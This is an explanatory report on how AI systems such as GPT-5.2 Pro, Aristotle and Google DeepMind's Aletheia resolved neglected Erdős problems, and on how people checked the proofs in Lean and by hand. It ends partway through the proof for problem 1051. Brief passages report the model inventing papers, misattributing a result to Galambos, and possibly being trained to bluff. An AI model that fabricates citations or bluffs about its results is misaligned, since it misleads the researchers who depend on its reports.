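# AI solutions to neglected open problems in mathematics, and how they are checked

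## What is a neglected open problem, and what counts as solving one?

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. Many are conjectures, statements that somebody believes but cannot prove. Resolving a conjecture means proving or disproving it. A few open problems are famous, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers that dates from 1859 and that generations of mathematicians worked on. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had found a proof with the company's model Claude, and released it in a computer language made for checking proofs. Most open problems have received little attention since somebody wrote them down in a paper, a letter or a database entry. Since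 late 2025, AI systems have resolved a growing number of these neglected problems, some with almost no human help, and mathematicians have had to work out how to check the answers.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described such problems in The Atlantic in February 2026 as a long tail. The phrase comes from the shape of a graph that ranks open problems by how much work people have put into them. A few famous problems form a tall peak at one end, and the many problems that almost nobody has worked on form a long, low tail.

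An obscure problem can stay open for decades without being hard. An expert who could solve it in an afternoon may never hear of it, or may prefer to spend their limited time on work that brings more reward than answering an isolated question. The Erdős problems are the best-known collection of such questions, and in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that, for the most part, solving one need not have broader implications. Howlett adds that a solution to an obscure one often goes unnoticed, is rarely worth sending to a journal, and is rarely cited.

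*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that this happens. The researchers ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems listed as open, and they attributed the open status of those it settled to "obscurity rather than difficulty". They thought the right expert could easily have settled any of these, with perhaps one exception. Their judgment doesn't cover the hundreds of problems the system didn't settle, which may be neglected, hard, or both.

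A lack of published work on a problem is hard to interpret. Attempts on a famous problem leave a record of partial results, failed methods, and examples that show why the obvious approach breaks down, and this record is evidence that the problem is difficult. A problem that almost nobody wrote about after it was posed has no such record. Mathematicians may have thought about a question from 1961 for sixty years or for one evening, and its age does not show which.

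### Erdős and his problems

The questions Sutherland had in mind come largely from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as networks and families of sets. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed questions throughout them. According to *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, an older collection of his questions, he believed that a well-chosen problem isolates an essential difficulty in a field and gives a benchmark for progress. He also mailed problems to mathematicians around the world, often with a cash prize that he paid himself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the prize might be $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars for a problem he thought important or difficult.

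Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, liked these problems but found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. In early 2023 he started a list for his own use and put a couple of hundred problems online as the website Erdős Problems. He hoped modern techniques would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult questions. In August 2025, with nearly 1,000 problems on the site, he added a comment section, and a community of professionals, students and hobbyists grew around it.

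Bloom writes in the site's FAQ that he wants to include all the interesting Erdős problems, by his own admittedly subjective standard. He includes any problem that carried a prize or appeared on one of Erdős's published problem lists, but usually leaves out remarks such as "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma. He also includes some questions by other people that Erdős liked and repeated, and he sometimes rewords a problem to make it easier to read.

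Several sources have reported how many of the problems had been solved by different dates. The earliest and latest counts below come from Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which charts the database's data file.

| Date | Problems listed | Resolved | Unresolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 | Willems |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
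| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | Willems |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because some labels in the database fall between "open" and "solved", as Huschenbeth (2026) noted in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, and people sort them differently. Overall, the resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2% in thirteen months. The number of unresolved problems barely changed, because the list grew by 229 problems.

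A problem's status can also change from "open" to "solved" without a new proof. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI had much to do with it, 111 problems made this change, and Quanta Magazine points out that some had been solved years earlier. Howlett estimated that about 100 more did so with AI help between October 2025 and February 2026, and most of that help was literature search.

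### What the label "open" means

Under each open problem, Bloom prints a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website". He adds that papers he does not know of may solve it in part or in full, and asks readers to search for them before putting serious effort into the problem.

Bubeck and colleagues, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), state this as a rule of thumb: "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. They learned this from Problem 490, which one of them found beautiful enough to bring up at an informal meeting of graduate students. The solution turned out to have been in print since 1976, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

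So the label reflects the result of a search that may not have been thorough. It doesn't measure how difficult a problem is or how much effort has gone into it. Problems 90 and 1102, for example, would have counted equally as open until they were solved. Problem 90, the unit distance problem, is about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. Numerous papers had addressed it before an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it in May 2026. Problem 1102 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member has a repeated prime factor. Erdős posed it in 1981, and the first comment on its page dates from October 2025. The commenter, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. He made progress on the problem within weeks, without AI.

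Adamczewski and Bloom draw the same contrast in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 problems that Bloom picked for interest and difficulty. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, forgotten until his website popularised them, and solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The unit distance problem and a few others were the exceptions.

Of the 645 problems the database listed as unresolved in October 2026, 593 had the plain label "open", which Bloom reserves for questions that no finite computation can settle. A finite computation could settle another 40, at least in one direction (proof or disproof). Each of the remaining 12 is a statement that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove, cannot disprove, or can neither prove nor disprove.

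### Other places where neglected problems collect

Erdős's list gets the most attention, but it is small. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database of number sequences, such as the primes or the Fibonacci numbers. Each sequence has an entry with formulas, references and remarks. Contributors who notice a pattern but cannot prove it can record it as a conjecture. A Google DeepMind team collected 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia and selected 500 for AI systems to attempt (Adamczewski 2026, *OEIS Open*).

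Volunteer editors screen submissions to the OEIS and reject sequences that are ill-defined, contrived or uninteresting, but this is a lower bar than a journal's. Adamczewski kept 492 conjectures for his own tests and traced them to 127 people, though one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them. He thinks most of the conjectures have probably had little attention. Because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, they are easier than many other problems to state exactly in a form that a computer can check.

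Specialists also keep their own lists. The Kourovka Notebook collects unsolved problems in group theory, the algebra of symmetry. The mathematician Ben Green maintains a list of open problems, a list in Vienna covers quantum theory, and people post research questions on the website MathOverflow. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have been translating problems from all of these sources, and from Erdős and the OEIS, into a computer language. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 1,642 open problems translated so far.

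### Language models, agents and two kinds of proof

The AI systems in this report are built on language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. By repeating this step, the model produces whole sentences and, if it is strong enough, whole proofs. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions.

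An agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. Liu gives the usual definition as the equation agent = model + harness, where the harness is all the software around the model. For example, the model might write a request to search the literature halfway through an argument. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues. Other tools let the model run calculations or keep notes. A harness can also start a second copy of the model, which has not seen how the first copy arrived at its proof, to check the proof for mistakes.

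The output is one of two kinds of proof. An informal proof, the kind mathematicians have always written, mixes ordinary prose with symbols. For example, if two whole numbers are even, we can write them as 2*k* and 2*m*, and their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), which is also even. A reader checks such a proof by following the argument, and the author leaves out whatever a competent reader can fill in. In a research paper, the omitted steps can be large, and experts can disagree about whether a step is standard.

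A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. The author writes both the statement and the argument in a computer language, and a program checks every step mechanically. Most of the work on neglected problems uses Lean, a proof assistant, meaning a language for writing such proofs together with the program that checks them. In Lean the same argument about even numbers can look like this:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
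  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that if *a* and *b* are even whole numbers, then *a* + *b* is even. The other three lines prove it by taking *k* as half of *a* and *m* as half of *b*, then giving *k* + *m* as half of the sum. A built-in procedure, `omega`, does the remaining arithmetic. The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that covers much of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good deal beyond it.

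A mathematician can state an open conjecture in Lean without proving it, by writing the word `sorry` where the proof should go. An AI system then has to replace the `sorry` with a proof that Lean accepts. In October 2026, the database recorded a Lean solution for 313 of the 576 resolved Erdős problems.

### What counts as a solution

When an AI system correctly answers a problem listed as open, several different things may have happened. Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 answers they judged correct and relevant into four kinds.

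Two were autonomous resolutions, in which the system, as far as anyone could tell, found the first correct solution by itself. Another two were partial solutions, in which the system was the first to answer one of several questions the problem asked. In four cases the system worked out a correct solution, but people then found an older one in print. Feng and colleagues call this independent rediscovery. One of these was Problem 1089, which a passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered, though the paper's authors apparently didn't realise they had solved an Erdős problem. The last five were literature identifications, where the system reported that a published paper already contained the solution.

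All 13 answers were useful to readers of Bloom's database, who had thought the problems were open, but only four added anything to mathematics. That number could fall, because an autonomous resolution becomes a rediscovery if someone finds an earlier paper containing the solution. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

Anyone who claims to have solved an open problem, with or without AI, must show that the proof is valid, that it proves the statement the problem's author intended, and that the result is new.

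Lean can check only whether a proof is valid, and only if the proof is formal. An informal proof needs one or more competent readers. Judging whether the statement proved is the intended one requires knowing what the problem's author meant, which the wording does not always make clear. Erdős problem 872, for example, describes a game in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers, and no chosen number may divide another. One player wants to prolong the game and the other wants to end it. Erdős asked how long the game can be made to last but did not specify who moves first, which may affect the answer. Feng and colleagues call a solution technically correct if it answers the problem as literally worded, and meaningfully correct if it answers the problem as its author meant it.

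When a problem has been neglected, it is harder to establish what its author meant and whether a solution is new. Generations of specialists have argued over the exact statement of a famous problem, and they know who has proved what. The person checking an AI's answer to a neglected problem may be the first to read the question closely since its author wrote it down, and the first to search properly for earlier work. That search has to include work older than the problem itself. The American mathematician Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question.

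## How was Erdős problem 728 solved with so little human input?

In the first week of January 2026, an undergraduate and a friend used a ChatGPT subscription to obtain a proof that settles Erdős problem 728. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The proof is short enough to follow and the participants worked in public, so it is fairly clear who did what.

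### The question

The factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so 5! = 120. If *a* + *b* = *n*, then *a*! · *b*! always divides *n*!, because the quotient counts the ways to choose *a* objects from *n* and so has to be a whole number. It is less clear what happens when *a* + *b* is larger than *n*. Write *k* for the excess, *a* + *b* − *n*. Problem 728, which comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, asks how large *k* can be if

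*a*! · *b*! divides *n*! · *k*!

The condition holds for some small numbers and fails for others. If *n* = 6, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, then *k* = 2. The left side is 120 × 6 = 720 and the right side is 720 × 2 = 1,440, so the condition holds. If *n* = 8, *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, then *k* is again 2, but the left side is 17,280 and the right side is 80,640, which is about 4.67 times as large, so the condition fails.

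The condition also holds trivially when *a* = *n*, because then *k* = *b* and the two sides are equal for every *b*. A sensible version of the question has to exclude this case, but for some time the version on Thomas Bloom's site did not. It required only that the excess be above a multiple of log *n* and that *a* and *b* not be too small compared with *n*, and *a* = *b* = *n* satisfies both conditions for every large *n*. (Here log is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. The log of a million is about 14.) Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the entry for the problem in the company's collection of Lean statements, calls the site's version trivial and adds an upper limit on the excess.

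January's work proved that for any positive constants *c*₁ < *c*₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples *a*, *b*, *n* meet three conditions: the divisibility holds, *a* and *b* both lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n*, and the excess *k* lies between *c*₁ log *n* and *c*₂ log *n*. The limits on *a* and *b* rule out trivial solutions. Because the constants can be arbitrarily large, no fixed multiple of log *n* is an upper bound on the excess.

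### The proof

The argument uses only triples near the middle: *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. After some cancelling, the condition becomes

C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*)

where C(*N*, *r*) is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose *r* objects from *N*. The two examples above have this form. In the first, *m* = 3 and C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20. In the second, *m* = 4 and C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70.

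One whole number divides another exactly when every prime occurs at least as often in the second number's factorization as in the first's. For example, 15 = 3 × 5 does not divide 70 = 2 × 5 × 7 because 70 has no factor of 3. The proof therefore compares, for each prime *p*, how many factors of *p* each side contains.

Kummer's theorem, a classical result about binomial coefficients, gives the number of factors of a prime *p* in C(2*m*, *m*). It equals the number of carries when you add *m* to itself in base *p*. For instance, 4 is written 11 in base 3, and doubling it gives 22 with no carry, so 3 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70.

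The other side, C(*m* + *k*, *k*), equals the product (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)…(*m* + *k*) divided by *k*!. Any *k* consecutive numbers contain either as many multiples of *p* as the numbers from 1 to *k* do, or one more, and the same goes for multiples of *p*², *p*³ and so on. Dividing by *k*! therefore leaves at most as many factors of *p* as there are in whichever of the numbers *m* + 1, …, *m* + *k* has the most. So it is enough to find an *m* such that, for every prime *p*, doubling *m* in base *p* produces at least as many carries as there are factors of *p* in any one of the next *k* numbers.

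Primes larger than 2*k* cause no difficulty, and an example in base ten shows why, although ten isn't prime. Suppose *m* + 3 is a multiple of 1,000. Then *m* ends in 997, and since those digits are all at least 5, doubling *m* produces a carry at each of the last three places. So three factors of ten in *m* + 3 produce three carries. The same thing happens in base *p* whenever the number added to *m* is less than half of *p*, which is always true for these primes.

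The primes up to 2*k* take more work. For these, the proof fixes a large number *M* and counts the whole numbers *m* from *M* to 2*M* that are bad in one of two ways.

- Some *m* have too few carries. Over the whole range, the base-*p* digits of *m* behave almost like random ones, and a good share of them (half for *p* = 2, a third for *p* = 3) are large enough to force a carry. Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how often a long series of coin tosses strays far from its average, shows that very few *m* have less than half the expected number of large digits.
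- For some *m*, one of the next *k* numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of *p*, which Sothanaphan calls a spike. Spikes are rare, because a multiple of a high power of *p* seldom comes up.

An *m* that avoids both faults has at least a constant multiple of log *M* / log log *M* carries, while each of the next *k* numbers has at most a constant multiple of log log *M* factors of *p*. For large *M*, the carries far outnumber those factors, so the property holds for *p*.

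The last step adds up the bad numbers over all the primes up to 2*k*. Because *k* is only a multiple of log *M*, there are few such primes, and the total is less than the number of candidates between *M* and 2*M*. At least one *m* is therefore good for every prime, though the proof doesn't identify it. Choosing *k* as *c* log *M* rounded down, with *c* between *c*₁ and *c*₂, puts the excess in the required window, and repeating the argument for ever larger *M* gives infinitely many triples.

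Terence Tao pointed out on the problem's page that the argument still works when *k* is as large as exp(*c*√log *n*) for some small constant *c*, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log *n*.

### From a prompt to a checked proof

Kevin Barreto, who was studying mathematics at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had taken some mathematics at college but left before finishing, used AI to get the proof. They had met in 2025 on a chat server about AI. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, they began by giving the free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's site, until an AI researcher gave each of them a subscription to the Pro tier. That let them use GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, and from December they gave it problems in batches.

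People chose the problems, but they had little idea which ones might be solvable. Nobody has published a count of the problems the pair tried and failed to solve, so the solution to problem 728 doesn't show how often the pair succeeds.

They learned early on that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem's answer was unknown. Barreto described their remedy to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". This rule of thumb comes from experience rather than measurement, but it is easy to apply by leaving the word "open" out of the prompt.

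Price also asks a chatbot for a solution, gives it to a fresh session to check, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. This screens out some errors, but a fresh session can miss others, and Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself. Barreto then helps him find mathematicians willing to read the remaining solutions. Companies' harnesses automate the same loop of solving and checking.

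At Christmas the pair had posted a proof for problem 333, but it turned out that Erdős had already settled that question himself. On 4 January Barreto announced a proof for 728. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced the informal argument, and a second AI system, Aristotle, had translated it into Lean.

The statement on the site was still vague, and nobody was sure which version Erdős had meant. Barreto's proof resolved one version. In the comments on the problem's page, participants discussed what the question should say, agreed on an interpretation, and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The rest of the work depended on these human decisions.

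On 5 January Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro and asked whether its argument could be upgraded to solve the version of the problem the forum had settled on. The model gave a new argument. Barreto ran Aristotle on it, and on 6 January he had a formal proof.

Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, writes proofs in Lean. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes the system's core as a search that starts from Lean code with `sorry` in the gaps and tries to fill each gap. At each step, Lean reports the current goal, which is what remains to be proved, and a language model proposes the next line or few lines. Lean runs them. If they fail, the search tries something else, and if they succeed, they either finish the goal or replace it with new ones. For example, a single line might split a goal about all primes into one case for *p* = 2 and another for odd *p*, and the search then has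 to prove both. Aristotle picks the line that looks most promising and works first on the hardest goal it leaves, since the attempt is most likely to fail there. It can also try to disprove a goal, which lets it abandon false ones.

Searching line by line is slow for a long proof, so Aristotle also works through lemmas, which are small intermediate theorems. It writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas, and translates the statement of each one into Lean, correcting the translation when Lean returns an error. It then searches for proofs of the lemmas and uses those it has proved to attempt the main theorem. If that attempt fails, a language model revises the list, keeping the proved lemmas and adding others, and the search starts again. Harmonic's researchers say the informal proofs have gaps and the translations contain mistakes, but the process yields enough correct lemmas to help.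 A version tuned for contest mathematics solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, with complete Lean proofs.

The search can also use an informal proof from outside as a guide, as it did here with GPT-5.2 Pro's argument. Aristotle doesn't have to follow the guide exactly. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, GPT-5.2 Pro's proof contained some minor errors, which Aristotle fixed without help.

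Boris Alexeev, another participant, then ran Aristotle on its own output to get a simpler proof. The resulting Lean file is good evidence that the argument is valid, but it is hard for most mathematicians to read. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the most active people on the forum, used ChatGPT to extract a readable proof from it. ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the text. Sothanaphan rewrote parts and checked all of it by hand, to the standard he would want for his own journal submissions. He also matched his lemmas to the Lean file, where, for example, the step from large digits to carries is `lemma_forced_carries_smallp`. Kummer's theorem was already proved in Mathlib.

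Other participants used AI tools to produce new write-ups of the proof, which Tao found more interesting than the solution. Mathematicians normally take a long time to write even one readable paper, and they avoid reorganising a finished one because it is laborious and could introduce mistakes. Here people produced new versions within days and could check them against the formal proof. Tao called an early version "still somewhat clunky" and thought a later one was close to acceptable for a research paper.

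The remaining job was to check whether the problem had already been solved. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found results credited to AI in older papers, searched for an earlier solution to problem 728 and found none.

### How autonomous was it?

Participants briefly disagreed about whether the second argument relied on a person's mathematical observation. Barreto said it did not, and Tao helped settle the matter by vouching that the result was autonomous. As far as the record goes, every idea in the proof came from GPT-5.2 Pro or Aristotle. People chose the problem, worded the prompts, decided what the question meant, noticed that the first answer fell short, asked for a better one, and searched the literature.

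Sothanaphan describes the problem as "fully resolved autonomously", while Tao wrote that it was solved "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on an initial attempt. Tao's wording is better because, although the proof itself can fairly be called autonomous, the machines would have stopped at an answer to a different question without the forum.

The claim that the problem was old is also weaker because the forum helped fix its statement. Erdős and his co-authors published their version in 1975, but according to Sothanaphan's dates, the forum settled on the intended reading only after Barreto's post of 4 January. The formal proof arrived on the 6th, so the problem had been open in that exact form for a day or so. Tao dates the corrected statement more loosely, to the preceding few months, but he also thinks the faulty wording helps explain why nobody had written about the problem.

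The method was not new either. In *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015), Carl Pomerance of Dartmouth College proved that for each fixed *k*, *m* + *k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost every *m*. He used Kummer's theorem and the idea that digits behave as if they were random. In the 2026 proof, *k* grows with *m*, and the divisor is a whole binomial coefficient rather than the single number *m* + *k*. When forum participants wrote to Pomerance, he replied on 11 January that a modification of his argument should give a similar result. He later wrote out the modified argument in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*.

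An older result comes even closer. In 1968 Erdős set a related problem in *Elemente der Mathematik*, and the published solutions show that if *k* is a small enough multiple of log *m*, the full product (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)…(*m* + *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost every *m*. C(*m* + *k*, *k*) is that product divided by *k*!, so it also divides C(2*m*, *m*). For small multiples of log *n*, the answer to problem 728 therefore follows in one line from work that was nearly sixty years old. The new result allows arbitrarily large multiples, which the old one does not cover. Sothanaphan proves that once *k* exceeds about 0.72 log *m*, the full product fails to divide C(2*m*, *m*) for almost every *m*, so beyond that point the argument needs the extra factor *k*! in Erdős's question.

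Tao thought the case showed a real increase in what the tools could do, and that it fitted the pattern of AI resolving Erdős problems with existing methods. That seems right, since a specialist with a correct statement of the problem could probably have done the same.

### Problems 729, 401 and 205

Variations on the same proof solved two more problems within a week. Problem 729, solved on 10 January, drops the factor *k*! and asks whether *a*! · *b*! can still divide *n*! if one ignores the small primes, with an excess above any chosen multiple of log *n*. For each prime *p* up to 2*k*, the argument for 728 produces more carries than it needs, by at least some constant times log *m* / log *p*. Without *k*! on the right, this surplus has to cover the factors of *p* in *k*!, of which there are at most *k*/(*p* − 1). As *p* grows, *k*/(*p* − 1) shrinks much faster than log *m* / log *p*, so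 the surplus is large enough for every prime beyond a certain size, and the problem exempts the primes below it.

Problem 401, solved on 11 January, is a more precise version of 729. It allows each small prime *n* extra factors on the right-hand side, whereas 729 ignores the small primes altogether. The actual shortfall is only a multiple of log *n*, so the same examples work. Sothanaphan credits both solutions to AI working autonomously. The solutions to the three problems are closer to one discovery than three, because those to 729 and 401 closely follow the proof of 728, though people noticed this only afterwards.

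Problem 205 is unrelated to them. It asks whether every large whole number is the sum of a power of two and a number *m* with fewer than log log *m* prime factors. Barreto and another forum user, again using ChatGPT and Aristotle, proved that the answer is no. For infinitely many *n*, subtracting any smaller power of two leaves a number with at least some constant times √(log *n* / log log *n*) prime factors, far more than the question allows.

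According to The Decoder, Tao estimated in January that only one or two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help.

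## What did an AI find when it tried 700 open problems?

From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave a system called Aletheia all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's site then listed as open. The team counted Aletheia's failures, whereas Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who solved problem 728 a month later, kept no public count of ChatGPT's. Feng and colleagues published the results in January 2026 and revised them in February. On Terence Tao's advice, they gave the wrong answers as much prominence as the right ones. They write that people who argue that AI speeds up science usually count only the successes and leave out the hours spent checking bad proofs, hunting for subtle errors and searching old papers.

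### How Aletheia works

Aletheia is an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that spends extra computation exploring several ideas in parallel. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a generator that drafts a solution, a verifier that looks for errors in it, and a reviser that amends it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Aletheia can therefore finish without an answer, so users don't have to read drafts that the verifier has rejected.

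All three parts work in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean. Only a tiny share of research mathematics exists in Lean, so a system writing in it would have had few published theorems to build on.

The developers separated checking from drafting because they noticed that a model often catches mistakes in a finished solution that it missed while writing it. This works best when the checker gets the solution without the long working that led to it. They aren't sure why this helps. Training may reward a model for bluffing when it has no answer, or pages of working may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

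Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the underlying model often cited papers that do not exist. Internet access alone did not fix this, so the developers trained the model extensively in using search tools. After that it rarely invented papers, but it still misreported real ones. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it.

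### From 700 problems to 13 correct answers

Aletheia's answers went through three rounds of judgment, each slower and more expert than the one before.

| When | Who or what judged the answers | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia's verifier | 212 possibly correct answers |
| Mostly finished by 21 December | Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own field | 27 candidates |
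| After that | Specialists on the team, who also consulted outside experts | 13 correct answers to the intended question |

The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors, including Barreto, with mathematical contributions. In the second round, the graders put speed ahead of accuracy because the team had only a few specialists and wanted them to spend their time on the most promising answers. The specialists then checked those answers carefully, turning to outside experts mainly when they were satisfied that a proof was right but could not tell whether it was new.

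The team gave a definite mark to 200 of the 212 answers. It found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 were meaningfully correct. The other 50 were valid answers to questions Erdős had not meant to ask. The team could not mark the remaining 12, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

The paper's headline success rate, 6.5%, is 13 out of the 200 marked answers. Those 13 are 1.9% of the 700 problems Aletheia tried, and the four answers that still appear to be new are 0.6%.

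These figures may slightly understate what Aletheia produced. The team had too few people to grade its output on the other 488 problems, so nobody knows whether the verifier rejected any correct solutions. The quick second round may also have lost some. It kept only 27 candidates, so it set aside at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers. Presumably the graders could see that most of those answered a trivial version of the question.

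The marks also depend on how strict the grader is. The team accepted answers with small errors or omissions, and graders did not always agree on what was small. Five mathematicians marked Aletheia's December answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because an important step rested only on unnamed "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". They argued but never agreed. For this one problem, the paper prints a proof from a later run instead.

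The 13 meaningfully correct answers fall into the four kinds described earlier:

| Kind of answer | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 652, 1051 |
| Solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Problem 992, one of those for which Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature, dates from 1964 and concerns how evenly certain sequences spread out between 0 and 1. István Berkes and Walter Philipp answered it in 1994, and Aletheia cited their paper correctly.

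To see how much the three-part design helped, the developers ran Deep Think alone on the same 13 problems, with the same underlying model and about twice as much computation per problem. It solved eight and missed problem 1040 and four of the five literature identifications, so Aletheia's advantage was mostly in finding papers. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the developers tested Deep Think only on problems that Aletheia had already solved.

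While the team was still checking for earlier solutions, outsiders independently reached five of the 13 answers, including the one for Problem 652.

### Why the number of new solutions kept falling

At one point the team believed that nine of Aletheia's solutions were new. The paper it posted in January counted five new solutions and eight from the literature, and the version of 5 February changed these figures to four and nine. Quanta Magazine gives the February figures, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, still gives the January ones. The paper on Aletheia's design, dated 11 February, was only partly updated. It refers to four autonomous solutions but then lists five problems.

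The extra problem on that list is 935. It concerns the powerful part of a number, which is the part of its factorization made up of primes that occur at least twice. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 2³ × 3² = 72. Erdős asked three questions about the powerful part of a product of consecutive numbers. Aletheia answered the second by showing that, for three or more consecutive numbers starting at *n*, the powerful part of their product can exceed any fixed multiple of *n*².

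The proof uses pairs of consecutive powerful numbers, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. The Pell equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1 gives infinitely many such pairs, with *n* = 8*y*² and *n* + 1 = *x*². Together they already contribute a factor of *n*(*n* + 1), slightly more than *n*². Aletheia then showed how to choose the pair so that *n* + 2 is divisible by the square of a prime as large as one likes.

After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that the question in problem 935 was almost identical to part of problem 367. He had posted the same construction on problem 367's page on 20 November, twelve days before Aletheia's run began. The team checked the logs and found that Aletheia had not opened the page. The comment was also too recent to have been in the model's training data. The team moved 935 to the independent rediscoveries, which reduced the count of new solutions to four.

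Feng and colleagues write that every such reduction came from sorting out the literature, and none from a mistake in a proof.

### Problem 1051: a sum that has to be irrational

The most substantial of the four answers settles a question from a 1980 problem book by Erdős and Ronald Graham. Take increasing positive whole numbers *a*₁ < *a*₂ < *a*₃ < … and add up the fractions

1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …

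If the numbers grow fast enough, must the total be irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it? Some condition on growth is necessary, because for the sequence 1, 2, 3, … the total is exactly 1. Erdős and Graham's condition was

lim inf *a*ₙ^(1/2ⁿ) > 1

In other words, there is some number *c* greater than 1 such that *a*ₙ is at least *c*^(2ⁿ) from some point on. One example is 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, where each number is the square of the one before. The total for this sequence is 1/2⁶ + 1/2¹² + 1/2²⁴ + …, which in binary has ones separated by longer and longer runs of zeros. The digits never settle into a repeating pattern, so the total is irrational.

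Most sequences grow less regularly. The condition sets a minimum for each term but no maximum, so a sequence can jump far above the minimum and then grow slowly until the minimum catches up. Erdős and Graham thought the condition "should be enough", but the only case they called fairly easy was that of sequences that grow much faster. *Irrationality of rapidly converging series* (Barreto, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces later theorems that cover some sequences but add requirements on divisibility and on how fast the terms grow relative to one another, neither of which Aletheia's proof needs.

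The proof first drops enough fractions from the front of the series that every remaining term of the sequence is at least 2, and renames those terms *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃ and so on. The dropped fractions add up to a rational number, so the original total is rational exactly when the remaining total is. The remaining terms still satisfy the growth condition.

The main tool is Mahler's criterion, a test for irrationality that Barreto and colleagues trace back at least to Fourier's proof that *e* is irrational. Suppose that a sum of infinitely many positive fractions equals *p*/*q*, and let *D* be a common denominator of the first *n* fractions. The remaining fractions add up to *p*/*q* minus a fraction with denominator *D*. This remainder is positive and a whole-number multiple of 1/(*qD*), so it is at least 1/(*qD*). The sum is therefore irrational if, for every possible *q*, the remainder is smaller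 than 1/(*qD*) for some *n*.

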